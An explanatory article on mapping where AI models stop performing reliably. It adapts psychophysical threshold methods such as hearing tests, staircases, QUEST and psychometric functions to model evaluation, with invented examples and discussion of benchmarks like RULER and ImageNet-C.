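# Mapping where AI models stop performing reliably: baselines, graded probes and thresholds

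## What does it mean to map where a model stops working reliably?

An AI model usually works under some conditions and fails under others. A vision model may correctly name the object in a sharp photograph but misname it in a blurred copy. A language model may correctly answer questions about a ten-page contract but get the same kind of question wrong when the contract is three hundred pages long. Mapping where a model stops working reliably means increasing one source of difficulty, such as blur or document length, in known steps, recording the success rate at each step, and finding where the rate falls below a stated standard. Much of the method comes from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how perception depends on the physical properties of a stimulus, as in the familiar hearing test.

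### The hearing test

In a pure-tone hearing test, a person wears earphones and presses a button when they hear a tone. Under the British Society of Audiology's *Pure-tone air-conduction and bone-conduction threshold audiometry with and without masking* (2018), the tester starts at a pitch of 1,000 hertz with a tone the person clearly hears, and lowers it in 10-decibel steps until the responses stop. The tester then raises the tone in 5-decibel steps until the person responds, lowers it by 10 decibels, and raises it again. The threshold at that pitch is the lowest level at which the person responds on at least half of these ascents, with a minimum of two responses. The tester repeats this at 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 500 and 250 hertz and plots the results on an audiogram, a chart of loudness against pitch. The American counterpart, ASHA's *Guidelines for Manual Pure-Tone Threshold Audiometry*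 (2005), also requires responses on at least half of the ascents.

Zero on the loudness scale marks roughly the faintest tone that people with normal hearing can detect. ISO (2019), the international standards body, takes its reference values from people aged 18 to 25 with healthy ears. Someone with a threshold of 40 decibels therefore needs a tone to be 40 decibels stronger than the faintest one a typical young adult can hear.

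Nearly every part of the hearing test has a counterpart in testing an AI model. Loudness is the *condition axis*, the property of the input that the tester varies in steps, and 30 decibels is one *level*. Each tone is a *probe*, a single test item at a known level. A series of tones from loud to faint is a *graded probe set*, provided nothing else about the tones changes. The young adults' performance is the *reference baseline*, against which the tester judges a drop. For an AI model, the baseline may be the performance of people, another model, chance, or the model itself in its best condition. Responding half the time is the *criterion*, the success rate that marks the drop-off, and the *threshold* is the level at which performance crosses it. A line through the thresholds at all the pitches is a *boundary*. The person usually hears tones louder than the boundary and misses fainter ones.

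An audiogram doesn't show how gradually the success rate changes around the threshold, which matters a good deal for AI models. Near the threshold, a person hears the same faint tone on some trials and misses it on others, so the success rate falls over a range of levels. A plot of success rate against level is the *response curve*, to which psychophysicists fit an S-shaped formula called the psychometric function. To save time, the audiologist skips most of the curve and finds only the point where it crosses the criterion.

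Setting the threshold at half is a convention that suits testing whether a person can hear a faint tone. Someone who relies on a model to read contracts will want far more than half of its answers to be right, and a stricter criterion moves the threshold toward the easy end of the axis. "Threshold" also has two other uses in writing about AI. Researchers who study how abilities grow with scale use it for the model size at which an ability first appears. AI companies use it in their safety policies for levels of dangerous capability that call for stronger safeguards.

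A map covers only the conditions the tester varied. The University of California, San Francisco guide *What an Audiogram Measures (and What It Misses)* warns that a person can pass a basic hearing test and still miss words in a noisy or echoing room. The British Society of Audiology tells clinicians not to treat the summary labels they draw from an audiogram as a measure of how well someone follows speech in background noise. In the same way, a response curve measured on blurred photographs doesn't show how the model performs on dim ones.

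### An invented example

Suppose a language model, Model A, answers 100 questions about a document at each of six lengths: 4K, 8K, 16K, 32K, 64K and 128K tokens. It gets 98, 97, 95, 88, 70 and 42 right. The model and its scores are invented. The questions are equally hard at every length, so only the amount of text changes.

A token is the unit in which language models take in text, often a word or part of a word. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, estimates that a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. K stands for a thousand, so the shortest documents here have about 3,000 words and the longest about 96,000. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200K tokens with about 500 pages, so the documents in the example run from roughly 10 to 320 pages. Several of Anthropic's models accept a million tokens, but a model that accepts a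 document may not answer questions about it reliably, and Model A's scores measure that reliability.

Input length is the condition axis, and each question is a probe. The reference baseline is the 98 right answers at 4K, and the criterion is 85% of that, or about 83. Model A meets the criterion at 32K but not at 64K, so the threshold lies between those two lengths, which form the *bracket*. A criterion of 90 right answers would move the bracket to 16K to 32K, and a criterion of 50 would move it to 64K to 128K. The point where Model A stops working is therefore defined only once the criterion is stated.

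### What an average hides

Over all 600 questions Model A scores 81.7%. Model B, also invented, has exactly the same average.

| Correct out of 100 | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98 | 97 | 95 | 88 | 70 | 42 | 81.7 |
| Model B | 90 | 88 | 84 | 80 | 76 | 72 | 81.7 |

Which model is more reliable depends on the accuracy a user needs. If the user needs 90% accuracy, Model A is reliable up to 16K tokens and Model B only at 4K. If 50% is enough, Model A fails somewhere between 64K and 128K, while Model B meets the threshold over the whole tested range.

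The tie also depends on how many questions the test has at each length. If 500 of the 600 questions were at 4K and 20 were at each of the other lengths, Model A would average 94.7% and Model B 88.3%. If the 500 were at 128K instead, Model B would lead with 73.9% to Model A's 49.9%.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, give this point a general form. They place every question of a benchmark (a standard test set for models) at a difficulty z between 0 and 1, and write s(z) for a model's success rate at that difficulty. The benchmark score is then

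S = (1/n) Σ s(zᵢ),

where the sum runs over the n questions. The score depends on the curve s, which belongs to the model, and on the positions zᵢ, which belong to the test. For 25 popular benchmarks they estimated the positions from the record of which models solved which questions. In ten of the 25, the questions would have to move by at least a tenth of the difficulty range, on average, to be evenly spread. Eight had an empty stretch at least that wide. In AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems that developers use to monitor training, the widest empty stretch covers 18% of the range. A model could improve only within that stretch, and its score need not move at all, however often the developer reruns the test.

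Their difficulty scale comes from the models' own successes and failures, so it ranks the questions without showing what makes them hard. By contrast, a condition axis such as input length is known before any model answers, and a user can check a document's length before handing it over.

Near-ties like this also occur in real models. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sorted mathematics problems into five levels of difficulty. They trained five copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each on a single level, and tested every copy on all five levels. The copy trained on level 4 averaged 80.0% and the copy trained on level 5 averaged 80.1%. On level 4 problems, the level 4 copy scored 80% and the level 5 copy 73%. On level 5 problems, the level 4 copy scored 57% and the level 5 copy 64%. If the criterion is 75%, the level 4 copy falls below it between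 levels 4 and 5, and the level 5 copy between levels 3 and 4.

That contrast is weaker evidence about the models than it looks, because each copy was tested partly on its own training problems. Chen and colleagues also ran a separate experiment with held-out questions, using the version with the best overall score for each training level. In that experiment, the level 4 copy did slightly better on level 5 problems, 55% to 52.5%. Scores there move in steps of 2.5 points, as they would with 40 questions per level, so the lead may be a single question. The original contrast still shows that two averages can be a tenth of a point apart while the scores at individual levels differ by seven points in opposite directions. How far these models differ on new problems is much less clear.

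Audiologists have the same problem. They classify hearing loss as mild, moderate, severe or profound by averaging a person's thresholds at five pitches, from 250 to 4,000 hertz, and an average of 21 to 40 decibels counts as mild. A listener with a threshold of 30 decibels at every pitch would have the same average as one with thresholds of 10 at the three lowest pitches, 40 at 2,000 hertz and 80 at 4,000. Both losses would count as mild, although the second listener can barely hear high tones. The British Society of Audiology cautions that these averages "do not imply any particular configuration of hearing loss".

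Choosing a model by its average score can be reasonable. *Position* (2026), a paper about the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims, says that engineers with a deadline cannot run a full statistical analysis for every comparison, and that the model with the best average is a sensible pick for many applications. But it also says that the top-ranked model can still fail on the tasks a given user cares about. Someone who picks a chemistry tutor by its average over the 57 subjects of MMLU, a broad knowledge test, may choose a model that is weak in chemistry.

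A theorem by Sun and colleagues helps determine when the defence works. The gap between two models' scores on a benchmark can differ from the gap on a user's own mix of tasks by at most L × W, where L caps how fast the gap changes with difficulty, and W is the average distance the questions would have to move to turn the benchmark's mix into the user's. If one model beats another by five points at every level, L is zero and every mix of questions gives a five-point gap, so the average is safe. It is also safe if the benchmark's mix matches the user's, because W is then zero. Models A and B are a bad case because the gap runs from 8 points in A's favour at 4K to 30 points in B's favour at 128K, which readers can see only from the two curves.

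Each point on a curve is less precise than the overall average because it rests on fewer questions. With 600 questions, Model A's average is known to within about 1.3 percentage points (one standard error), but with only 100 questions at 32K, the success rate there is known to within about 3. A less demanding option is to publish a second number beside the average. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) proposes HARMONY, which measures how evenly a model's performance is spread over a benchmark's subdomains. A low value suggests that the average represents few of them. But a measure of evenness ignores the order of the parts, so it could not show that Model A's trouble starts beyond 32K tokens.

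### The case for whole curves

In 2018, deep-learning systems often did worse on robots than their benchmark scores had suggested. *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics* (Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues, 2018) attributes much of this gap to how the systems were evaluated. A summary score on a fixed set of images averages over one mixture of conditions, but a robot will face a different mixture, including scenes that nobody collected in advance. Simple changes in rotation, scale and occlusion were enough to make recognition systems fail, yet researchers seldom tested a model across the full range of such changes.

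They addressed this problem by borrowing the procedure of psychophysics. The tester first finds the view of an object that the model recognises best, then alters the image step by step and records the success rate at each step, using millions of images if necessary. Because the test starts from the best view, performance can only stay level or get worse. The tester plots each model's success rates as a curve and compares the whole curves on one chart, which also includes human curves.

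The human curves were central to the argument. On a standard face-detection dataset, people and models both scored at the ceiling, so they would have seemed equal if only their scores were compared. The response curves showed a wide gap in favour of people. That finding concerns the face detectors of the time, but the reasoning still applies. If every image in a test is easy for both people and models, the test cannot show which of them does better on harder images. Sünderhauf and colleagues concluded that anyone who says a model matches human performance should have to show it across varying conditions. They did not want to abolish datasets, which developers still need for training and initial screening of models.

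Thresholds also come in useful units. *Psychlab* (Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated psychology laboratory in which AI agents take the same tests as people. In its eye test, the subject reports which way the opening in a C-shaped figure points as the figure shrinks, so the threshold is a size. An engineer whose application involves details of a known size can use that threshold to tell whether an agent is a candidate for the job, which an average reward would not show. Model A's curve has the same use. Someone who wants 90 right answers in 100 can cut long documents into pieces of 16K tokens, at least where no question depends on two distant pieces. Leibo and colleagues read a flat curve as a sign that the condition has no effect on performance, in which case the tester can drop that axis and use the probes on a different one.

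## How does psychophysics measure a threshold?

Gustav Fechner, a German physicist, founded psychophysics with a book published in 1860. Nobody can inspect another person's sensations, so the tester controls the stimulus exactly and asks the subject a question simple enough for a one-word answer. Ehrenstein and Ehrenstein's *Psychophysical Methods* distinguishes two kinds of threshold. The absolute threshold is the weakest stimulus a person can detect, and the difference threshold is the smallest change from a standard stimulus that a person can notice. Each of Fechner's three methods can measure both kinds.

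### Fechner's three methods

In the method of adjustment, the subject turns a dial until a tone becomes just audible, or until an audible tone just disappears, and the tester averages the settings. In Ehrenstein and Ehrenstein's example, a subject turning up a 500-hertz tone first hears it at 5 decibels on one attempt and 5.5 on another. The subject stops hearing it at 4 and 4.5 decibels when turning it down, so the threshold is the average of the four settings, 4.75 decibels. The method is fast, but the subject has to decide what counts as "just audible". According to Macmillan's *Absolute Threshold*, a textbook demonstration, researchers rarely use it because the results vary so much.

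In the method of limits, the tester changes the level in fixed steps and the subject answers only "yes" or "no". An ascending series starts with a stimulus too weak to detect and stops at the first "yes". A descending series starts with an obvious stimulus and stops at the first "no". In a worked example with three series of each kind, the answers change at 5.5, 4.5 and 4.5 on the way up and at 3.5, 2.5 and 3.5 on the way down. The overall average is 4, but the ascending average is more than a step and a half above the descending one. A subject who has just said "no" five times may say it again out of habit, and averaging cancels the effect only if the habit is equally strong in both directions. The estimate can also depend on the step size and the starting level (Levitt, 1971, *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics*).

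The method of constant stimuli breaks up the sequence. The tester chooses five to nine levels in advance and presents each at least 20 times in random order, so the subject cannot tell what is coming. Ehrenstein and Ehrenstein give these results for seven levels with 50 presentations each:

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times detected | 1 | 3 | 12 | 20 | 37 | 45 | 50 |
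| Percentage | 2 | 6 | 24 | 40 | 74 | 90 | 100 |

Detection rises from 40% at level 4 to 74% at level 5. A straight line between those two points crosses 50% at 4 + (50 − 40)/(74 − 40), or 4.29. If the subject's sensitivity never varied, detection would jump from 0 to 100% at a single level. The rise is gradual largely because sensory systems are noisy.

The test of Model A, with 100 questions at each of six document lengths, follows the same plan. The plan is inefficient because most trials (each one presentation and one answer) fall at levels well away from the threshold. The seven-level example takes 350 trials to find one threshold. However, the tester sees the whole curve and can check whether it has the expected shape.

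### What a "yes" means

In the form described so far, all three methods rely on the subject's own report. Two people with equally good hearing can therefore end up with different thresholds, because one says "yes" at the slightest hint of a tone and the other waits until they are certain. Trials with no tone reveal this difference. Signal detection theory uses them to estimate separately what Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, calls discriminability and bias. The yes/no task is much older than the theory, but McNicol explains in *Threshold theory* that signal detection theory derives different measures from such tasks than classical psychophysics did.

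The theory supposes that every trial gives the subject some amount of internal evidence for a tone. The evidence varies even in silence. In the standard version, the evidence on silent trials follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A tone raises the mean to d′ (pronounced "d-prime") and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The subject says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off, which the subject can place anywhere.

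Let H be the hit rate, the share of tone trials that get a "yes", and FA the false-alarm rate, the share of silent trials that do. Let z(p) be the point on a standard normal distribution with a proportion p of the distribution below it, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)].

The first quantity is sensitivity. The second, criterion bias, is the distance of the cut-off above the midpoint between the two distributions. A positive c means the subject is reluctant to say "yes". (This use of "criterion" has nothing to do with the success rate that marks a threshold.)

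Suppose two listeners each get 100 trials with the same faint tone and 100 silent trials. The cautious listener says "yes" on 50 tone trials and 7 silent ones, while the willing listener says "yes" on 84 tone trials and 31 silent ones. For the cautious listener, d′ = 0 − (−1.48) = 1.48 and c = 0.74. For the willing listener, d′ = 0.99 − (−0.50) = 1.49 and c = −0.25. Their hearing is equally good, but if the threshold is defined as the level at which a person says "yes" half the time, this tone is at the cautious listener's threshold and well above the willing listener's.

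Forced choice reduces the problem by removing the option to say "no". The tester presents two intervals, with the tone in one of them at random, and asks which one contained it. The listener compares the evidence from the two intervals. The difference has mean d′ and standard deviation √2, so a listener with no preference between the intervals is right with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both listeners would score about 85%.

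Listeners can still be biased toward one interval. A listener with the same d′ who leans toward the first interval by one unit of evidence would get 96% right when the tone comes first and 64% when it comes second, averaging 80%. The tester can detect the bias by comparing the two rates, which is one reason to put the tone in each interval equally often.

Forced choice also uses trials on which the subject feels unsure. In 1892, *The Psychophysics of Movement* advised against accepting "doubtful" as an answer, on the grounds that observers are right more often than wrong even when they have little or no confidence. The response format still matters. *Dos and don'ts of psychophysical methods for interpretability of psychometric functions* (2019) concludes from a formal analysis that some methods and formats cannot separate what a subject senses from how the subject decides and responds.

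### The psychometric function

On a two-choice task even a deaf subject is right half the time, so the response curve starts at 50%. It may also stop short of 100%, because people blink, lose concentration or press the wrong button. The psychometric function allows for both:

ψ(x) = g + (1 − g − l) F(x).

Here ψ(x) is the success rate at level x, g is the guess rate and l is the lapse rate. F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Its location determines where along the axis it rises, and its slope determines how steeply. Without lapses, the formula assumes that the subject perceives the stimulus with probability F and answers correctly, and otherwise guesses and is right with probability g. This gives F + (1 − F)g = g + (1 − g)F. Lapses lower the maximum from 1 to 1 − l. The curve rises because a higher level usually means an easier stimulus. If a higher level is harder, as with document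 length, the tester can reverse the axis.

Several formulas will do for F. One of the most common is the Weibull curve, F(x) = 1 − exp[−(x/a)ᵇ], in which a sets the location and b governs the steepness. Take a two-choice task with a = 10, b = 3, a guess rate of 0.5 and a lapse rate of 0.02. The success rate is 56% at level 5 and 96% at level 15, and it never exceeds 98%. To find the 75% threshold, set

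0.75 = 0.5 + 0.48 F(x),

which gives F(x) = 0.521. Then (x/10)³ = −ln(1 − 0.521) = 0.736, and x = 9.03. With no lapses the threshold would be 8.85.

On a two-choice task, chance is 50%, so the 75% criterion is midway between chance and perfect performance. *Learning to Observe* (Dolhasz, Harvey and Williams, 2019) uses it for people judging which of two photographs is unaltered. On a four-choice task, chance is 25% and the midpoint is 62.5%, so a 75% threshold is a stricter standard than on a two-choice task.

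### How lapses distort a fitted curve

In practice the tester has to estimate the location and slope from the answers. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the curve that makes the observed answers most probable. Researchers commonly set l to zero to simplify the fit, but Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function*, showed that this can badly bias the estimates.

Their hypothetical subject does a two-choice task at six levels, with 50 trials at each. At the highest level, the subject gets the first 49 trials right, then blinks on the fiftieth, has to guess, and guesses wrong. The success rate at that level drops from 100% to 98%, and the slope of the fitted curve at the threshold drops by nearly half, from 1.045 to 0.560.

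Under the first curve, the probability of an error at the highest level is less than one in a trillion, so a single error is enough to rule that curve out. With the ceiling fixed at 100%, the fit can make the error more probable only by flattening the whole curve. When Wichmann and Hill let l vary, the fitted lapse rate was 1.4% and the slope barely changed, at 1.062.

The example is extreme because the highest level lies far above the rest. Wichmann and Hill therefore simulated seven more ordinary ways of placing six levels, with true lapse rates from 0 to 5%. Fixing l at zero underestimated the slope by up to 30% and shifted the threshold by up to about 8% of the stimulus range. These errors were largest when some of the levels were very easy. Extra trials did not reduce the bias but did shrink the error bars around the wrong value, so with 960 trials the true value often lay outside the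 95% confidence interval.

To correct this, Wichmann and Hill let l vary between 0 and 6%. This largely removes the bias from thresholds and slopes, although 120 trials were still too few for some placements. It does not estimate the lapse rate itself very well, because lapses are rare and only those on easy trials show up clearly in the data. This matters little to Wichmann and Hill, since psychophysicists treat lapses as a nuisance. But someone who relies on an AI model may care a lot about failures on easy inputs, and would need many easy probes to estimate how often they happen.

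### Staircases

A staircase saves trials by choosing each level based on the subject's earlier answers. Georg von Békésy introduced the method for hearing tests in 1947. In its simplest form, the next trial is one step harder after a right answer and one step easier after a wrong one. The level drifts toward the point where the subject is right 50% of the time, because a step in either direction is equally likely there. This works for yes/no answers if "yes" is treated as the right answer. It is useless on a two-choice task, because a subject can score 50% at any level by guessing.

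Levitt describes a family of rules that settle elsewhere. The best known makes the task harder after two right answers in a row and easier after any wrong one. Let p be the chance of a right answer at the current level. If answers are independent, the chance that the next move is harder is p × p. An easier move follows either a wrong answer, with probability 1 − p, or a right answer and then a wrong one, with probability p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p². The two moves balance when

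p² = 1 − p², so p² = 0.5 and p = 0.707.

At a level where the subject is right 90% of the time, the staircase's next move is to a harder level with probability 0.81. At 60% correct, that probability is only 0.36, so the staircase tends to move to an easier level. The levels therefore collect around the one where the subject is right 70.7% of the time. Requiring three right answers raises this figure to 79.4%, since p³ = 0.5, and requiring four raises it to 84.1%. A tester who wants 75% can return to the simple rule and make each step toward easier levels three times as large as each step toward harder ones.

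The tester usually stops after six or eight reversals of direction and averages the levels at which they occurred. According to Levitt, an initial step twice the best size reduces the method's efficiency by about 25%, while a step half the best size eliminates nearly all of it, because the trials are used up moving slowly toward the threshold. He advises starting with large steps and shrinking them. A single staircase measures slope poorly because it places few trials away from its target. Leibo and colleagues have run a related procedure on AI agents.

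### QUEST

A staircase uses only the last few answers to pick the next level. QUEST, which Andrew Watson and Denis Pelli published in 1983, uses all of them. King-Smith and colleagues (1994), in *Efficient and Unbiased Modifications of the QUEST Threshold Method*, explain how it works. The tester begins with a probability distribution over possible thresholds, based on experience with other subjects. QUEST presents the level at the peak of the distribution. After the answer, it multiplies the probability of each candidate threshold by the chance that a subject with that threshold would have answered in that way:

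qᵢ(T) = p(rᵢ | xᵢ, T) × qᵢ₋₁(T).

T is a candidate threshold, xᵢ is the level on trial i, rᵢ is the answer, and q is the distribution over candidate thresholds before and after the trial. The probability p comes from a psychometric function whose shape the tester has to assume. The tester uses the updated distribution to choose the next level.

Suppose a subject's threshold is 10, 20 or 30, with each equally likely. The tester presents level 20 on a two-choice task, which subjects with these thresholds would get right 95%, 75% and 60% of the time, respectively. Rescaled to total 100%, the probabilities of the three thresholds become 41%, 33% and 26% after a right answer, or 7%, 36% and 57% after a wrong one. A wrong answer raises the average threshold from 20 to 25, while a right answer lowers it only to 18.5 because the subject could have guessed correctly.

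King-Smith and colleagues found in simulations that presenting stimuli at the mean of the distribution gives more precise thresholds than presenting them at its peak. They call this version ZEST. Both versions treat the slope as known. Watson's *QUEST+* extends the method to estimate the slope and the lapse rate too.

Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, compared adaptive methods with constant stimuli in simulated tests of 60 to 120 trials. For subjects with ordinary rising curves, ZEST and four related methods had median biases below 1%, against more than 3.5% for constant stimuli. Part of that gap comes from the fitting. They fixed the lapse rate at 1.75%, while their simulated subjects lapsed at rates from 0.5 to 3.5%, and they acknowledge that constant stimuli would have done better if the fit had estimated the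 lapse rate. The adaptive methods were also much more precise, and the two best were 3.6 times as precise as constant stimuli at 120 trials.

### What the methods assume

A fitted threshold is reliable only if the assumptions behind it hold. Wichmann and Hill recommend comparing the scatter of the data around the fitted curve with the scatter in simulated data that obey the assumptions. Too much scatter means that an assumption has failed, but the test doesn't identify which one. Researchers therefore have separate ways to check or relax each assumption. The list below was drawn up with human subjects in mind, and several items on it may not hold for AI models.

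1. The axis is ordered. Each step must change the stimulus by a known amount in a known direction. Vision researchers calibrate their screens for this reason, as Dolhasz and colleagues did before showing people brightened and darkened photographs. When no physical measure exists, researchers can ask subjects to compare stimuli in pairs and build a scale from the answers. QUEST+ can run such comparisons.

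2. The curve is monotone, meaning that performance never gets worse as the stimulus gets stronger. Levitt regards this as the one assumption a staircase cannot do without. It fails in depth perception, where people see depth from small differences between the two eyes' images and lose it when the differences become too large. On the falling side of such a curve, a wrong answer makes the staircase raise the level, which makes the task harder still. In the simulations by Chopin and colleagues, methods that assumed a rising curve misjudged the thresholds of such subjects by a median of more than 4,000%. Methods that allowed for a peak brought this below 5%. For the two best, the allowance cost nothing at 120 trials even when the curve did rise steadily. Many researchers have simply discarded data with a peak.

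3. Trials are independent, so one answer does not affect the next. Random order and interleaved staircases make it harder for subjects to anticipate the level. Levitt also gives a direct check. The tester runs two identical staircases at once, taking trials for one only after a "yes" and for the other only after a "no". If answers are independent, the two thresholds should agree within sampling error. For one listener detecting a 250-hertz tone, the expected difference was about 1 decibel.

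4. The subject is stable. Practice can lower a threshold during a session and fatigue can raise it. If the tester pools trials from before and after such a shift, the combined curve is flatter than either original, a problem that bears on the work of Wallis, Baker and colleagues (2012), in *The slope of the psychometric function and non-stationarity of thresholds*. A staircase can follow a slow drift, and the midpoints of its successive runs show whether there is one.

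5. The guess and lapse rates are constant. With n choices and no preference among them, the guess rate is 1/n by design. In yes/no tests, researchers measure false alarms with blank trials. King-Smith and colleagues report a "yes" on 942 of 29,940 blanks in one set of experiments and 1,305 of 58,778 in another, or 3.1% and 2.2%. For lapses, *Bayesian Method for Repeated Threshold Estimation* recommends a few very easy trials in every block, which steady the estimate.

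6. Stimuli at the same level are interchangeable. Two tones of the same pitch and loudness are, for practical purposes, identical. Two photographs brightened by the same amount are not, because the change may be obvious in one and hard to see in the other. Dolhasz and colleagues therefore gave up the assumption and measured separate thresholds for each of 300 photographs. Even with QUEST choosing the levels, this took 120 people, each of whom saw 15 photographs in at least 20 versions.

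7. The subject cooperates, which means understanding the task and trying to do well. Wichmann and Hill say that a subject who lapses on more than 6% of trials needs "extra encouragement or, possibly, replacement". Someone who answers at random is harder to catch, because a flexible curve can fit noise. When Chopin and colleagues allowed for a peak, the method of constant stimuli reported a measurable threshold for more than half of their random responders. The best methods did so for about 4% after 60 trials and 0.15% after 120.

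## What should a drop in performance be measured against?

A criterion of "85%" can mean 85 right answers in 100, or 85% of the same model's score on short documents. An evaluator can compare a score with a fixed mark, the model's own best condition, another model, chance, or human performance. Each baseline helps the evaluator answer a different question about the same response curve, and any of them can be misleading.

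### A fixed mark or the model's own best score

A fixed mark tells a user whether a model is good enough for a particular job. Comparing a model with its own best condition shows how much the condition costs it. Model A, from the invented example, gets 98 answers right at 4K tokens and 70 at 64K, so the extra length costs it 28 answers. The two kinds of criterion put the thresholds of Models A and B in these brackets:

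| Criterion | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 90 right answers in 100 | 16K to 32K | 4K to 8K |
| 85% of its own 4K score | 32K to 64K | 32K to 64K |
| Half its own 4K score | 64K to 128K | beyond 128K |

To meet the threshold in the middle row, Model A must get 83.3 answers right, while Model B, which started lower, needs only 76.5. Both models fall in the same bracket, even though Model B gets six more answers right at 64K.

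A relative criterion therefore favours models that start with low scores. Suppose Model C gets 40 answers right at 4K and 36 at 128K. It keeps 90% of its best score, so it passes both relative criteria at every length while getting most of its answers wrong. An evaluator can avoid this by setting a minimum score as well as a limit on the drop.

A fixed mark has a different weakness, because it doesn't account for flaws in the test. If the answer key is wrong on 12 of the 100 questions, a model that answers every question correctly will score 88. It will miss a 90% criterion at every length, even though length doesn't affect its answers.

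### RULER and its borrowed pass mark

By 2024, developers were advertising language models that accepted 32K, 128K or a million tokens. The usual check was the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the tester hides one sentence in a long filler text and asks the model to retrieve it. Most models did this almost perfectly. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced a harder test with 13 tasks. Some hide several needles or add decoys that resemble the right one. Others ask the model to follow a chain of variables that share a value, find the most common words in a long list, or answer a question when most of the paragraphs supplied are irrelevant. A program generated 500 examples of each task at each of six lengths from 4K to 128K tokens, or 39,000 probes in all. *RULER* tested 17 models.

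Hsieh and colleagues then used another model's score to define satisfactory performance. Llama2-7B, a small open model that accepts 4K tokens, averaged 85.6% over the 13 tasks at that length, and they made this the pass mark for every model at every length. They defined a model's effective context length as the longest tested input at which it scored above that mark.

| Model | Claimed length | Effective length | 4K | 16K | 32K | 128K |
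|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 1M | over 128K | 96.7 | 96.0 | 95.9 | 94.4 |
| GPT-4 | 128K | 64K | 96.6 | 95.2 | 93.2 | 81.2 |
| Phi3-medium | 128K | 32K | 93.3 | 91.1 | 86.8 | 46.1 |
| GradientAI's Llama3 | 1M | 16K | 95.1 | 90.8 | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| LWM | 1M | under 4K | 82.3 | 73.7 | 69.1 | 65.0 |
| LongAlpaca | 32K | under 4K | 60.6 | 56.6 | 43.6 | 0.0 |

All 17 models claimed at least 32K tokens, and ten passed at that length. Only Gemini-1.5-Pro passed at every length tested, up to 128K, which is about an eighth of the million tokens it claimed. The other 16 fell below the pass mark before reaching their claimed lengths. Phi3-medium behaves much like Model A, and its thresholds under the three criteria above fall in the same three brackets.

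The results also include real models that resemble Model C. LongAlpaca and Mistral-v0.2 both keep more than 85% of their own 4K scores up to 16K tokens, but at 16K Mistral-v0.2 scores 87.2% and LongAlpaca 56.6%. At 128K, LWM keeps 79% of its 4K score and GradientAI's Llama3 keeps 76%, yet the Llama3 model scores higher at every length. Hsieh and colleagues noticed this conflict between absolute performance and relative decline. A fixed pass mark at least prevents a weak model from being assigned a long effective length.

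But the mark is arbitrary, because it depends on Llama2-7B's score rather than on what users need. If Llama2-7B had scored 84%, five of the 17 models would have had longer effective lengths, and three of those would have gone from 32K to 64K. GradientAI's Llama3 fell 0.2 points short of the mark at 32K, which could easily be chance, since each average rests on 6,500 probes and has a standard error of up to about 0.4 points.

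Researchers still use RULER regularly. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes it as the main long-input test during the Mellum2 language model's training. *RBS-Attention* (2026) uses it to check the quality of a faster way of processing long inputs. *One ruler to measure them all* (Kim, Russell and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to 26 languages, and a successor, *RULERv2*, compares 31 models on tasks that progress from basic retrieval to problem solving. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs* (Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues, 2026) uses RULER to test small models at input lengths of 4K, 16K and 32K. It cuts the input to fit models that accept less text, so a score listed at 32K may come from a model that received only 4K.

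Commercial models now score 100% on some of the tasks. In *Merlin* (2026), a Gemini model did so on a retrieval task with decoys at both 8K and 16K tokens. On a question-answering task, a Claude model got 38 of 50 right (76%) at 8K and 37 of 50 (74%) at 16K. If an evaluator applied the 85.6% mark to that task alone, Claude's effective length would be under 8K, even though it got only one fewer answer right when the input doubled. These results give little reason to blame length for the errors at 8K. Later tests of long inputs try to separate the effect of length from other causes of error more carefully.

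### Dividing by another model's errors

A second model can also serve as a unit of measurement. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which takes photographs from the standard ImageNet collection and damages them in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression. Each corruption has five severities. Some are harder to see through than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each network's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For one corruption, the corruption error is

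CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅),

where E is the network's error rate at each severity and A is AlexNet's.

Suppose a network gets 36, 48, 60, 71 and 80% of the images wrong at the five severities, while AlexNet gets 60, 70, 78, 86 and 91% wrong. The corruption error is the ratio of the totals, 295/385, or 77%, so the network makes about a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet. These error rates are invented, but the result is close to the published average of 76.7% over all 15 corruptions for ResNet-50, a later network.

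ResNet-50 was also much better on undamaged photographs, with an error rate of 23.9% to AlexNet's 43.5%. To find out how much each network *lost*, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted its clean error at every severity before dividing. The example then gives

(295 − 5 × 23.9) / (385 − 5 × 43.5) = 175.5 / 167.5 = 105%,

and ResNet-50's published average was also 105.0%. By this measure it lost slightly more than AlexNet did. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two networks and that better accuracy explained most of the improvement on damaged images.

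The newer network is less robust than AlexNet if the drop is measured in percentage points, but not if it is measured as a share of clean accuracy. AlexNet gets only 56.5% of clean images right, so it has fewer points to lose. In the example, its average accuracy falls to 23%, which is 41% of its clean accuracy. The newer network falls from 76.1% to 41%, which is 54% of its clean accuracy. Anyone who calls the newer network "less robust" therefore has to say which measure they are using.

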